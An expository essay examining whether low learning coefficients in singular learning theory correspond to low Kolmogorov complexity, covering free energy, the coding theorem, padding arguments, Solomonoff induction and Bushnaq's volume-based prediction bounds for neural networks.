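# Whether degenerate neural network solutions correspond to short programs

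## The learning coefficient, Kolmogorov complexity and the claimed link

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it, and neural networks are now its best-known application. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how many parameter settings near a solution do almost as well. Kolmogorov complexity, from the theory of computation, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. It is the standard formal measure of simplicity.

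Some researchers suspect that the learning coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity are connected in neural networks. Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) sets out the background hypothesis that deep learning succeeds because training amounts to a search for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Furman discusses singular learning theory as one way to make this hypothesis rigorous. If the solutions with a low learning coefficient were also the ones that a short program could describe, theorems about the coefficient would help explain why trained networks find general rules when they could have memorized their examples.

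### Weights, loss and functions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. If there are d weights, a choice of values for all of them is a point w in d-dimensional space. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w predicts the data. Here it is the average, over examples, of the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output. Training adjusts w to lower the loss.

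In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse distinguishes a network's parameter space, its function space, and the parameter-function map, which sends each parameter w to the function the network computes with it. This map is many-to-one. For example, a common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, also leaves it unchanged. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the function.

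A ReLU unit can be rescaled at practically every setting of the weights, so the rescaling hardly distinguishes one solution from another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician calls such symmetries generic and boring for this reason. Idle units are more informative, because a network can leave a unit idle only if it can do the task without it. How much freedom a solution has from idle units depends on the function and on how the network computes it.

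Training loss alone does not determine which function a network learns. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, including random labels. The parameter settings that fit the data will therefore include some that follow a rule and some that amount to a lookup table, and their losses may be identical. Any preference between them has to come from something other than the loss, and degeneracy is one candidate.

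### Measuring the room around a solution

Take a solution w₀ at which the loss has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the share of the ball whose loss lies within ε of L(w₀). As ε goes to zero this share shrinks, and the learning coefficient is the exponent that governs how fast. The definition in Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which adapts a theorem of Watanabe's to a single solution, is

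V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that plenty of nearly-as-good settings remain even at a strict tolerance. The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, that is, equal to its own Taylor series near each point. ReLU networks violate the condition, although smooth units can approximate a ReLU.

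Three small losses show how the exponent behaves. In each case let every parameter range from −1 to 1.

For L(w) = w², the loss is within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε out of a total length of 2, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

With L(w) = w⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter. Now w must lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. The only exact solution is still w = 0, so a solution can be degenerate even if the loss isn't exactly constant along any direction.

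The loss L(w₁, w₂) = w₁²w₂² vanishes whenever either parameter is zero, so its exact solutions form a cross. The loss is within ε of zero when the product w₁w₂ lies between −√ε and √ε. Look at the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive. For w₁ below √ε every value of w₂ qualifies, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger w₁, the other parameter can go up to √ε/w₁, and integrating this from √ε to 1 contributes √ε · log(1/√ε), or half of √ε · log(1/ε). The other quarters are mirror images, so

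V(ε) = ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

The exponent is 1/2 and the logarithm appears to the first power, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The ordinary bowl w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1.

The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* gives the general rule for products of this type. (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the name for λ in algebraic geometry.) For a loss of the form w₁^(2k₁) · w₂^(2k₂) · …, λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2kᵢ), and m is the number of parameters that attain it. Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss into this form piece by piece, so λ is always rational. Finding the coordinates by hand is feasible only for small models.

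In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a solution. There λ equals d/2 at every solution, which is the largest value it can take at an exact fit. Each parameter that can vary freely without changing the predictions lowers λ by one half, so in simple cases 2λ counts the parameters that affect the predictions. It need not be a whole number, since 2λ is one half in the w⁴ example. Different solutions of the same network can have different values of λ, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines the global learning coefficient as the smallest of these local values.

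### Why a Bayesian learner favours low λ

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a spread of probability over all parameter settings. After n examples it multiplies the density at each w by e^(−nL(w)) and rescales so that the total is one, which gives the posterior. The amount of posterior probability near a solution w₀ is thus proportional to the integral of e^(−nL(w)), weighted by the prior, over the neighbourhood of w₀. Minus the logarithm of that integral is the free energy F, so a low free energy means a high posterior probability. Watanabe's formula for it is

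F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the solution. There are smaller corrections, the largest of them −(m−1) log log n.

The second term comes from the volume law. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, because their exponential weight is tiny, while settings within about 1/n of the minimum count almost in full. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL) · V(1/n), or e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula, nL + λ log n.

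If two solutions fit equally well, the nL terms cancel, and the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ are n raised to the difference between the coefficients, ignoring constants. With 10,000 examples and coefficients of 10 and 12, the odds are a hundred million to one. The more degenerate solution is favoured because more of the parameter space near it fits the data well, even without a preference for simplicity in the prior.

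When the losses differ, the more accurate solution eventually has the lower free energy, though sometimes only after a lot of data. Suppose the solution with λ = 12 has a loss lower by 0.001 per example. At 10,000 examples, its lower loss reduces its relative free energy by 10 units, but its higher λ adds about 18, so the less accurate solution is still favored. At 100,000 examples the figures are 100 and 23, and the more accurate solution is favored. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) describes the same succession for Turing machines, with short, inaccurate machines giving way to longer, more accurate ones as data accumulates.

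All this concerns Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Skalse argues that the difference is not serious because gradient descent empirically behaves much like Bayesian sampling. A commenter on Skalse's essay replied that the difference matters more than people realise, because without it one cannot explain why networks trained on modular addition sometimes still memorise. Levine treats the question as open, which seems safer. The free energy formula is a theorem about posteriors, so it supports predictions about trained networks only to the extent that training resembles sampling from a posterior.

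### Estimating λ in a large network

For a network with millions of weights nobody can compute V(ε) directly, so researchers sample. The procedure of Lau and colleagues starts at the trained solution w₀ and lets the weights wander. Each step combines a gradient computed on a small batch of data, a dose of random noise, and a pull back towards w₀ that keeps the walk local. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss along the walk − loss at w₀).

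If the loss hardly rises as the walk moves the weights, the estimate is low. The scaling comes from another of Watanabe's results, that when the walk's inverse temperature is 1/log n, the average of nL exceeds its minimum by about λ log n. In the examples above, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the estimate, a quartic direction adds 1/4, and a perfectly flat one adds nothing, as expected.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the correct values are known from theory, and found it accurate. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy, even when training loss had fallen to nearly zero in most runs. This is some evidence that ordinary training pushes networks towards degenerate solutions. The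 true values are unknown for large language models, so estimates for them are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute values.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print it. The K of a function f is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) when given x. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a 133-character C program that prints the first 15,000 digits of pi, so that sequence has low complexity even though it looks patternless. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

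An object's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine, but only up to a constant. If machine B can simulate machine A with a simulator s bits long, then any program for A runs on B with the simulator placed in front of it. So the complexity of any object on B is at most its complexity on A plus s. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) extends the argument to machines with limited time and memory, provided that B has enough of both to run the simulation. The constant matters little for long strings but more for short ones. A toy network may compute a function whose shortest program takes a few hundred bits, and switching programming languages can change that length by as much. For such functions, it makes sense to compare complexities on one fixed machine and to read little into any single value.

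No algorithm computes K. If one did, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed could not be that complex. One can always prove an upper bound on K by giving a program that prints the string, but lower bounds cannot always be proved. An experiment on real networks therefore has to replace K with a quantity that a computer can calculate.

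The appeal of K for learning theory goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal learner that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Like K, this learner is uncomputable. The Bayesian network resembles it, with λ in place of program length. This resemblance suggests that the two learners have the same preference, but does not establish it.

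### A number of bits and a rate of growth

The temptation is worth resisting, since λ and K are not the same sort of quantity. Locating a region that takes up a share V(ε) of the space takes −log₂ V(ε) bits, just as it takes three bits to pick out one eighth of a map. This is a description length, in the same units as K. By the volume law,

−log₂ V(ε) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) − (m−1) log₂ log(1/ε) − log₂ c.

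Halving ε adds about λ bits to the description, so λ measures how fast the description grows with precision and does not measure how long it was to begin with. The table gives the bits at three tolerances for the losses above and for a steeper version of the first.

| Loss | λ | Bits at ε = 2⁻¹⁰ | Bits at ε = 2⁻²⁰ | Bits at ε = 2⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 · w² | 1/2 | 15.0 | 25.0−5.0 = 20.0 | 25.0 |
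| w⁴ | 1/4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 30.3 |

The middle entry for 1,000,000 · w² is 20.0 bits. That loss needs ten more bits than w² at every tolerance because its valley is a thousand times narrower, but the two have the same λ. The extra bits come entirely from the constant c, so at a coarse tolerance, ranking two solutions by bits can give the opposite order from ranking them by λ.

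A theorem in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives a code that achieves this rate. A sender and a receiver who already share a network architecture can transmit n data points by first sending suitable parameters for the network and then the data encoded with its help. The message exceeds the best possible length by λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a bounded remainder. Urdshals and colleagues also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher estimates of λ were harder to compress. This is good evidence that λ tracks description length relative to an architecture, but it doesn't establish how long a program would have to be without the shared architecture.

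Murfet drew much the same distinction in replying to Skalse, arguing that K measures the information needed to specify a machine from scratch, whereas λ measures the additional information needed to refine a parameter that is already almost right.

Another difference is that K is a property of a function, once the machine is fixed, while λ is a property of a parameter setting and also depends on the architecture and the input distribution. Skalse calls it a type error to say that a function has a low λ, since the same function may have a low value in one architecture and a high one in another. Even within a single model, the function does not determine λ. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that two algorithms with identical predictions can have different local geometries, so a Bayesian posterior can favour one over the other. The simulation argument limits how much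 a change of machine can alter K, but no general theorem similarly limits how much a change of architecture can alter λ.

### Two claims

People who assert a link between degeneracy and short programs may be making either of two claims, and they do not always make clear which.

The short-to-degenerate claim is that if a function has a short program, some network solution computing it has a low learning coefficient. The usual justification is the padding argument, that a short program leaves more of a fixed-length code free to vary. Clift and colleagues proved an early result of this type for a smoothed Turing machine, showing that the global learning coefficient λ is at most a constant times a measure of program length.

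The converse, degenerate-to-short claim is that if a network solution has a low learning coefficient λ, a short program computes the same function. Inferring from a low measured λ that a network has found a simple rule requires this claim. An upper bound on λ does not establish it, because complicated functions could also have a low λ without violating the bound.

Two simple models show that each claim can hold without the other. Here a solution counts as degenerate if its λ is far below d/2, the value for a regular model. In a linear regression with 1,000 independent inputs and one weight for each, every solution has λ = 500, which equals d/2. The short-to-degenerate claim fails because the function that always returns zero has a very short program but no degenerate solution. The degenerate-to-short claim holds trivially, because the model has no degenerate solutions. The second model multiplies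 a single input by a single weight and has 999 other weights that have no effect. Every solution has λ = 1/2, so every function the model can express has a highly degenerate solution, and the short-to-degenerate claim holds. The degenerate-to-short claim fails because one of those functions is multiplication by a number with a million arbitrary digits, which no short program computes.

Neither model closely resembles the neural networks used in practice. Skalse accepts that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objects that singular learning theory does not prove it. The theory's theorems apply to regression with unused weights as well as to transformers, so any link between degeneracy and short programs must come from the particular architecture's parameter-function map.

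## Counting programs on a universal Turing machine

The padding argument is clearest on a universal Turing machine, the kind of machine used to define K. Its programs are bit strings, so there is no smooth parameter space and no learning coefficient. The share of bit strings that carry out a computation replaces neighbourhood volume. The short-to-degenerate claim is then that a computation with a short program has a large share of the bit strings, and the degenerate-to-short claim is the converse.

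### Padding a short program

Fix a code length T and give every T-bit string the same probability, 2^(−T). The machine reads its code from left to right. Suppose that programs are self-delimiting, meaning that the bits read so far determine whether the program is complete, and the machine stops reading once it is.

Now take a self-delimiting program p of ℓ bits, where ℓ is at most T. Every T-bit code that begins with p makes the machine do the same thing, because the machine stops reading at the end of p. The other T − ℓ bits can take any values, so there are 2^(T−ℓ) such codes. Their total probability is

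2^(T−ℓ) · 2^(−T) = 2^(−ℓ).

The code length has dropped out, and each extra bit of program halves the probability.

With T = 20 there are 1,048,576 codes. A 5-bit program leaves 15 bits free, so it has 2^15 = 32,768 completions, or one code in 32. A 12-bit program leaves 8 bits free and has 2^8 = 256 completions, or one code in 4,096. The 5-bit program is therefore 128 times as likely. Lengthening the codes to 30 bits multiplies both counts by 1,024 and leaves the ratio at 128.

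A function usually has programs besides its shortest one, and these can only add to its share of the codes. So as long as T is at least K(f), at least a fraction 2^(−K(f)) of all codes compute f, which is the short-to-degenerate claim for codes.

### Plain and prefix-free machines

Textbooks usually obtain the same weights from a prefix-free machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 could belong to one such machine, but 0 and 01 could not. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, define the universal probability m(x) of a string x as the chance that the machine prints x when its input comes from fair coin flips:

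m(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that print x.

The factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that the coin flips begin with p.

On a plain machine, one program can be the beginning of another. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq gives every T-bit code the same prior probability, 2^(−T), with no term for program length. Short programs still get more total probability because more of the codes implement them.

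Programs on a plain machine need not be self-delimiting, so the padding could change their output. Bushnaq avoids this by making the machine monotone, which means it writes its output from left to right and can never erase any of it. The output here is a probability, which the machine can keep printing to more digits. If a short program already produces the whole infinite output, no later bit can alter it.

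A program that prints a finite answer needs a way to mark its own end. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a standard method. The marked version starts with a row of ones, one for each binary digit of the program's length, followed by a zero, the length in binary, and then the program itself. The length of a 1,000-bit program has ten binary digits, so the marked version takes 1,021 bits. The overhead grows only with the logarithm of the program's length.

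### Whether simplicity counts twice

The Solomonoff prior weights each program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ). In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Bushnaq asked whether short programs get their bonus twice, once from this weight and once from having more padded versions. Adding 1,000 arbitrary bits of dead code, which never runs, to a 1,000-bit program gives nearly 2^1000 programs of 2,000 bits that all make the same prediction. A commenter objected that one can add the same dead code to a 2,000-bit program, so padding gives the shorter program no net advantage.

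The objection is correct for the Solomonoff prior, which sets no maximum length. If marking off the dead code takes g bits, the 1,000-bit program has 2^(1000−g) padded versions of 2,000 bits, each with weight 2^(−2000). Together they add 2^(−1000−g) to the original weight of 2^(−1000), an increase of less than 0.1% for g = 10. A 2,000-bit program padded to 3,000 bits gains in the same proportion. The odds between the two programs therefore stay at 2^1000 to one, so the prior counts simplicity only once.

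The objection fails when codes have a maximum length, because a longer program then leaves less room for dead code. In codes of T bits, the 1,000-bit program has 2^(T−1000) completions and the 2,000-bit program has 2^(T−2000). The odds are again 2^1000 to one, this time from a uniform prior. Program length would be counted twice only if each T-bit code were also weighted by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program it begins with. The odds would then be 2^2000 to one.

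Another commenter in the same discussion observed that some such penalty is unavoidable. The number of programs of up to n bits grows exponentially with n, so a probability distribution over all programs has to give long ones exponentially little weight on average.

### The coding theorem

Padding does not rule out that a string with no short program could have a large share of the codes, by having a great many long programs. Levin's coding theorem of 1974 does rule it out. In the form that Hutter and colleagues give, it reads

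−log₂ m(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where K is the prefix-free version of Kolmogorov complexity and O(1) stands for an error that stays below a constant. The constant depends on the machine but not on x. For plain complexity the match is looser, with an error that can grow logarithmically.

The theorem combines two inequalities. The first, m(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x)), follows from the padding argument, since the shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) by itself. The second, m(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)) for some constant c, is harder to prove, because it requires constructing a short program for every likely string.

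An algorithm can assign each output x a short codeword by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever a program of ℓ bits halts and prints x, the algorithm adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total for x. Each time the total passes a new power of one half, 2^(−k), the algorithm reserves an unused codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The total approaches m(x) from below, so x eventually receives a codeword at most two bits longer than −log₂ m(x).

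A prefix-free set with given codeword lengths exists whenever the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most one. These codewords always meet that condition. For each x, the sum is less than m(x), because the codewords for x all have different lengths and so add up to less than twice the contribution of the shortest, which is itself small enough that doubling it gives less than m(x). The values m(x) are probabilities of different outcomes, so their sum over all strings is at most one.

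A fixed program can decode any codeword by repeating the procedure until it reserves that codeword, then printing the corresponding string. If this decoder takes d bits, placing it in front of the codeword gives a program for x of at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 + d bits. For example, if 2^50 100-bit programs print x, then m(x) is at least 2^(−50), so x has a program of at most 52 + d bits. This proves the degenerate-to-short claim for strings, though the short program may be extremely slow.

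### From strings to functions

It is less clear that the second inequality carries over to functions, which are what networks compute. Nate Soares, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, proposed measuring a function's complexity as −log₂ of the total weight of all its programs, where a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). Two 17-bit programs then count for as much as one 16-bit program. This measure can rank functions differently from the length of their shortest programs. Suppose the only programs that fit the data are one 4-bit program that predicts 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict 1. The shortest program predicts 0, but the total weight is 1/16 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so Solomonoff induction favours 1.

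Commenters told Soares that the two measures differ by at most a constant, and Soares accepted the correction for finite strings. Lang argues that the commenters were probably wrong about functions, unless someone finds a different proof. The proof above raises the running total for x when it observes a program print x. We can't keep such a total for a function, because no general procedure can confirm that a program agrees with a given function on infinitely many inputs.

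Lang's own account of Solomonoff induction, which starts from degeneracy and does not use Kolmogorov complexity, has a related difficulty. Lang supposes that a universal monotone machine produced the observed history from a uniformly random code. The first part of the code describes a possibly probabilistic rule for generating histories, and the rest supplies the rule's random bits. The prior probability of a rule is then the chance that a random code begins with some description of it. A rule can therefore have a high prior probability either because it has a short description or because it has enough long ones.

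This prior depends heavily on the machine. Following an argument by Cole Wyeth, one can build a second universal machine that accepts a description only if it is written twice. The probability of a rule with a single 100-bit description then falls from 2^(−100) to about 2^(−200), and no constant factor bounds such losses for all rules. The prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, however, changes by at most a constant factor when its machine changes. So a rule's share of the codes cannot match the length of its shortest description on every machine, even though Lang's prior and the usual one give the same probabilities to observed sequences up to a constant factor.

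The obstacle in the proof disappears for functions on a fixed finite set of inputs, because one can run a program on every input and compare the resulting finite table of outputs. The proof then works as it does for strings, with a constant that also covers a description of the input set. Toy networks often have finite input sets, so the comparison with the coding theorem is reasonable for them.

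### A bound on prediction error

The padding argument also limits how badly a Bayesian learner can predict. Suppose a probabilistic program μ produces a label, 0 or 1, for each input. The learner starts with equal weight on every T-bit code and predicts with the weighted average of the codes' probabilities. After each label, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its loss is again the negative log of the probability it gave to the label, now in bits.

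Multiply the learner's predictions for N labels together. The rescaling factors cancel, and the probability that the learner gave to the whole series is

P(y₁ … y_N) = 2^(−T) · (the sum, over all codes, of the probability each gives to y₁ … y_N).

No term in the sum is negative, so leaving some out can only reduce it. Keep just the codes that carry out μ. If the shortest program for μ has C bits, with C at most T, these codes make up at least 2^(−C) of the total, and therefore

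P(y₁ … y_N) ≥ 2^(−C) · μ(y₁ … y_N).

Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that the learner's total loss is at most C bits more than the loss of μ itself. On average, the loss of μ is the entropy of the labels, the part of the data that nobody could predict. So

expected total loss ≤ C + entropy of the labels.

*From SLT to AIT* derives this bound for any number of examples, without assuming anything about where the inputs come from. For example, their source may change completely halfway through the data.

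If μ involves no randomness, the entropy is zero, so a learner whose data come from a 5-bit program will lose at most five bits in total, however long it runs. The learner loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, so it can do that at most five times. Solomonoff proved a similar theorem for squared error in 1978. As Hutter and colleagues state it for the prediction of binary sequences, the expected total squared error is at most K(μ) · (ln 2)/2, or about 347 for a μ of 1,000 bits.

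Short programs matter in this derivation only because they have a large share of the prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves in one line the general result that if a prior gives weight w to a hypothesis, the learner's loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most −log w. As noted in a long reply to *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch of Bushnaq's argument, Kolmogorov complexity enters only through the choice of prior. A prior that favoured a few arbitrary long programs would give an equally good bound whenever one of them was true. The bound therefore gives no independent reason to expect simple hypotheses to be correct.

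Padding explains why a prior with no term for length favours short programs. Sterkenburg doubts that this provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Replacing the fair coin flips with many other random sources, such as a biased coin, gives the same class of universal priors, but the weights no longer depend on length alone. The doubt seems justified for Occam's razor, but it matters less for the comparison with networks, where the question is which functions a particular prior over parameters favours.

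### Limits on time and memory

No computer can run this learner exactly, because no general procedure can determine whether a code will ever print its next digit. Bushnaq's bounded version stops every code after t steps, or sooner if it needs more than s memory cells. All 2^T codes could then be run in a finite time, though for T = 1,000 this would take far too long to be practical.

The program μ may now be too slow or too large to run. The derivation still works if one keeps the codes for some other predictor μ* that respects the limits. The result is

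expected total loss ≤ C(μ*) + entropy of the labels + excess loss of μ*,

where C(μ*) is the length of the shortest program for μ* within the limits, and its excess loss is the expected amount by which it does worse than μ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the examples). The bound holds for every available μ* at once, so the best choice can change as data accumulate. Suppose that a 50-bit predictor loses an extra 0.1 bits per example and a 500-bit predictor an extra 0.01. The 50-bit predictor gives the tighter bound up to 5,000 examples, and the 500-bit predictor gives it from then on.

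Switching to another machine adds the length of a simulator to the bound, as it does for K, if the new machine has memory larger by a constant factor and time of order t log t.

The guarantee is of little use if no predictor within the limits does well. Sterkenburg presents Hilary Putnam's argument that such cases exist for every computable learner. One can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the learner gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, and the learner loses at least one bit on every prediction. The bound still holds, and it implies that no program within the learner's limits can generate the sequence. The obvious program for it has to run the learner, and therefore all 2^T codes.

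### Bits that the machine never reads

The count of 2^(T−ℓ) completions is exact because the machine never reads the bits after p, so they can take any values without affecting the computation. An unused weight in a neural network, however, remains part of the circuit, and a large enough value may disturb the units that perform the computation. Bushnaq tried to prove the analogous bound for transformers that simulate a Turing machine, but had difficulty making the unused parameters harmless at every setting. *From SLT to AIT* reports that the attempts kept multiplying the program length by a factor greater than one. A factor of two would reduce the guaranteed share of a 5-bit program from 1/32 to 1/1,024.

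## From counting programs to measuring volume in neural networks

In a neural network, the natural replacement for a share of codes is a share of weight settings. The second half of *From SLT to AIT* makes this replacement and derives a bound on prediction error very similar to the one for programs. The bound holds for any network, but whether a network's volumes follow program lengths is a separate and mostly open question.

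### The share of weights that match a function

Suppose a network has D weights and takes inputs x from a set X. With weights w, it assigns probability f(y|x, w) to each label y, which is either 0 or 1. The Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a cube of side L, so every weight lies between −L/2 and L/2. Otherwise it works like the learner that averages over programs.

Choose a reference setting w* and a tolerance ε. A setting w matches w* if

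|log₂ f(y|x, w) − log₂ f(y|x, w*)| ≤ ε for every input x in X and both labels y.

Bushnaq then defines

C(w*, ε, f) = −log₂ (volume of the matching settings / L^D).

This is the number of bits it takes to locate a network that behaves like w*. For example, if six of a network's ten weights have no effect, and each of the other four must lie in a particular 1/64 of its range, the matching share is (1/64)⁴ = 2^(−24), so C is 24 bits. The six weights with no effect add nothing to C, just as unread bits after the end of a program add nothing to its length.

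Matching settings count no matter where they are in the cube, so symmetries also reduce C. A layer of ten distinct units has 10! orderings, about 3.6 million. If the matching regions for these orderings do not overlap, C is about 22 bits lower than for one ordering alone. The learning coefficient λ does not reflect this reduction, because a fixed number of copies changes only the constant in the volume law.

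The proof of the error bound follows the one for programs. The probability that the learner gives to a whole series of N labels is an average over the cube:

P(y₁ … y_N) = (1/L^D) ∫ f(y₁|x₁, w) · … · f(y_N|x_N, w) dw.

As before, keeping only the matching settings can only reduce this. At each of those settings, every factor is at least 2^(−ε) times the corresponding factor for w*. The matching settings take up a share 2^(−C) of the cube, and therefore

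P(y₁ … y_N) ≥ 2^(−C) · 2^(−Nε) · f(y₁|x₁, w*) · … · f(y_N|x_N, w*).

Taking −log₂ of both sides and averaging over the labels that the true source would produce gives

expected total loss ≤ C(w*, ε, f) + Nε + expected total loss of w*.

For instance, if C is 24 bits at a tolerance of 0.01, the learner loses at most 34 bits more than w* over 1,000 examples. The bound holds for every w* in the cube, every ε and every N, wherever the inputs come from. A similar argument works for other priors, such as a Gaussian.

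### Worst case and average

The quantity C closely resembles −log₂ V(ε), the description length from singular learning theory, if V(ε) is also measured as a share of the whole cube. But V(ε) depends on the average error over the training distribution, while C depends on the worst error over all inputs in X. For example, if a classifier is trained on outdoor pictures of animals, changing a weight that affects only indoor pictures does not change the training loss, so V(ε) does not constrain that weight. C does constrain it if X includes indoor pictures. Because C covers every input in X, the bound still holds if the distribution of inputs over X changes. X can exclude inputs that are known never to occur, which may reduce C.

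The two quantities also differ in that V(ε) measures how far a network's predictions are from the true label probabilities, while C measures how far they are from the predictions of w*. The reference network w* can therefore be imperfect, and its errors appear as a separate term in the bound.

Bushnaq presumes that C would tend to be smaller than −log₂ V(ε), but the inequality seems to go the other way. If w* predicts the true label probabilities, any setting that matches w* within ε on every input has an average error of at most ε bits. Every such setting counts towards V(ε), so C must be at least as large as −log₂ V(ε).

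Another question in the essay is whether C grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for small ε, with λ′ in place of the learning coefficient λ. It does in a model with a single weight w between −1/4 and 1/4 that gives label 1 a probability of 1/2 + w. Take w* = 0 as both the reference and the truth. The log-probabilities change in proportion to w, so the matching settings lie within about 0.35ε of 0, which gives C ≈ log₂(1/ε) − 0.5 and λ′ = 1. The average error grows with w², so V(ε) includes settings within about 0.59√ε of 0, which gives −log₂ V(ε) ≈ ½ log₂(1/ε) − 1.2 and λ = 1/2. At ε = 2^(−10), the two description lengths are 9.5 and 3.8 bits.

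The same doubling occurs whenever X is finite, every input in X has a positive training probability, w* predicts the true label probabilities, and no network in the cube gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. The average error is then within constant factors of the square of the largest log-probability difference. A tolerance of ε for C therefore corresponds to a tolerance of about ε² for V, so λ′ is twice the global λ and the two exponents rank functions in the same order.

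In singular learning theory, the tolerance ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but Bushnaq's bound lets us choose it. If C grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε), the best choice for large N is ε = λ′/(N ln 2), which also shrinks like 1/N. With λ′ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the best tolerance is 0.0014, and the terms λ′ log₂(1/ε) and Nε add up to 109 bits, compared with 166 bits at a tolerance of 0.01. With few examples, a larger tolerance may give a better bound, and the constant part of C then matters more than λ′.

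### Two conjectures

Programs play no part in this bound. To bring them in, Bushnaq proposes two conjectures about exchanging a network for a universal machine M with limited time and memory. According to the first, a learner that runs programs on M has an expected total loss of at most

C(w*, ε, f) + C(f, M) + N(ε + ε̃) + expected total loss of w*,

where C(f, M) is the length of a description of the network architecture on M, and ε̃ allows for rounding. According to the second, a learner that uses the network has an expected total loss of at most

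C(μ*, M) + C(M, ε, f) + Nε + expected total loss of μ*,

where μ* is any program that M can run within its limits, C(μ*, M) is its length, and C(M, ε, f) is the number of bits needed to specify the machine M in the network's weights.

If both conjectures were true, switching from programs to networks would change a Bayesian learner little more than switching programming languages. The first conjecture is close to the degenerate-to-short claim and the second is close to the short-to-degenerate claim, but both use total volume instead of λ.

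Bushnaq expects something like the first to hold, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network to a chosen precision. A counting argument makes this more definite. Consider the codes that begin with a description of the architecture and use the bits after it as weights, rounded to a grid. Suppose that moving any setting to the nearest grid point changes no log-probability by more than ε̃. Every grid cell that contains a matching setting then has a grid point that matches w* within ε + ε̃. These grid points make up at least 2^(−C(w*, ε, f)) of the grid. Including the architecture, the share of codes is at least

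2^(−C(f, M) − C(w*, ε, f)),

and the bound follows as before. The main uncertainty is the rounding. Bushnaq leaves the exact meaning of precision open, and a network that amplifies small errors might need an impractically fine grid.

Under some conditions, a large share of codes implies a single short program. Suppose that X is finite and that the network's answer is the label with the higher predicted probability. If the probabilities under w* are far enough from even that all its matching settings give the same answers, then by the coding theorem a single program of about C(w*, ε, f) + C(f, M) bits, plus a constant, produces those answers. So a version of the degenerate-to-short claim holds here for total volume. It does not follow for λ, because λ leaves out the constant part of the volume.

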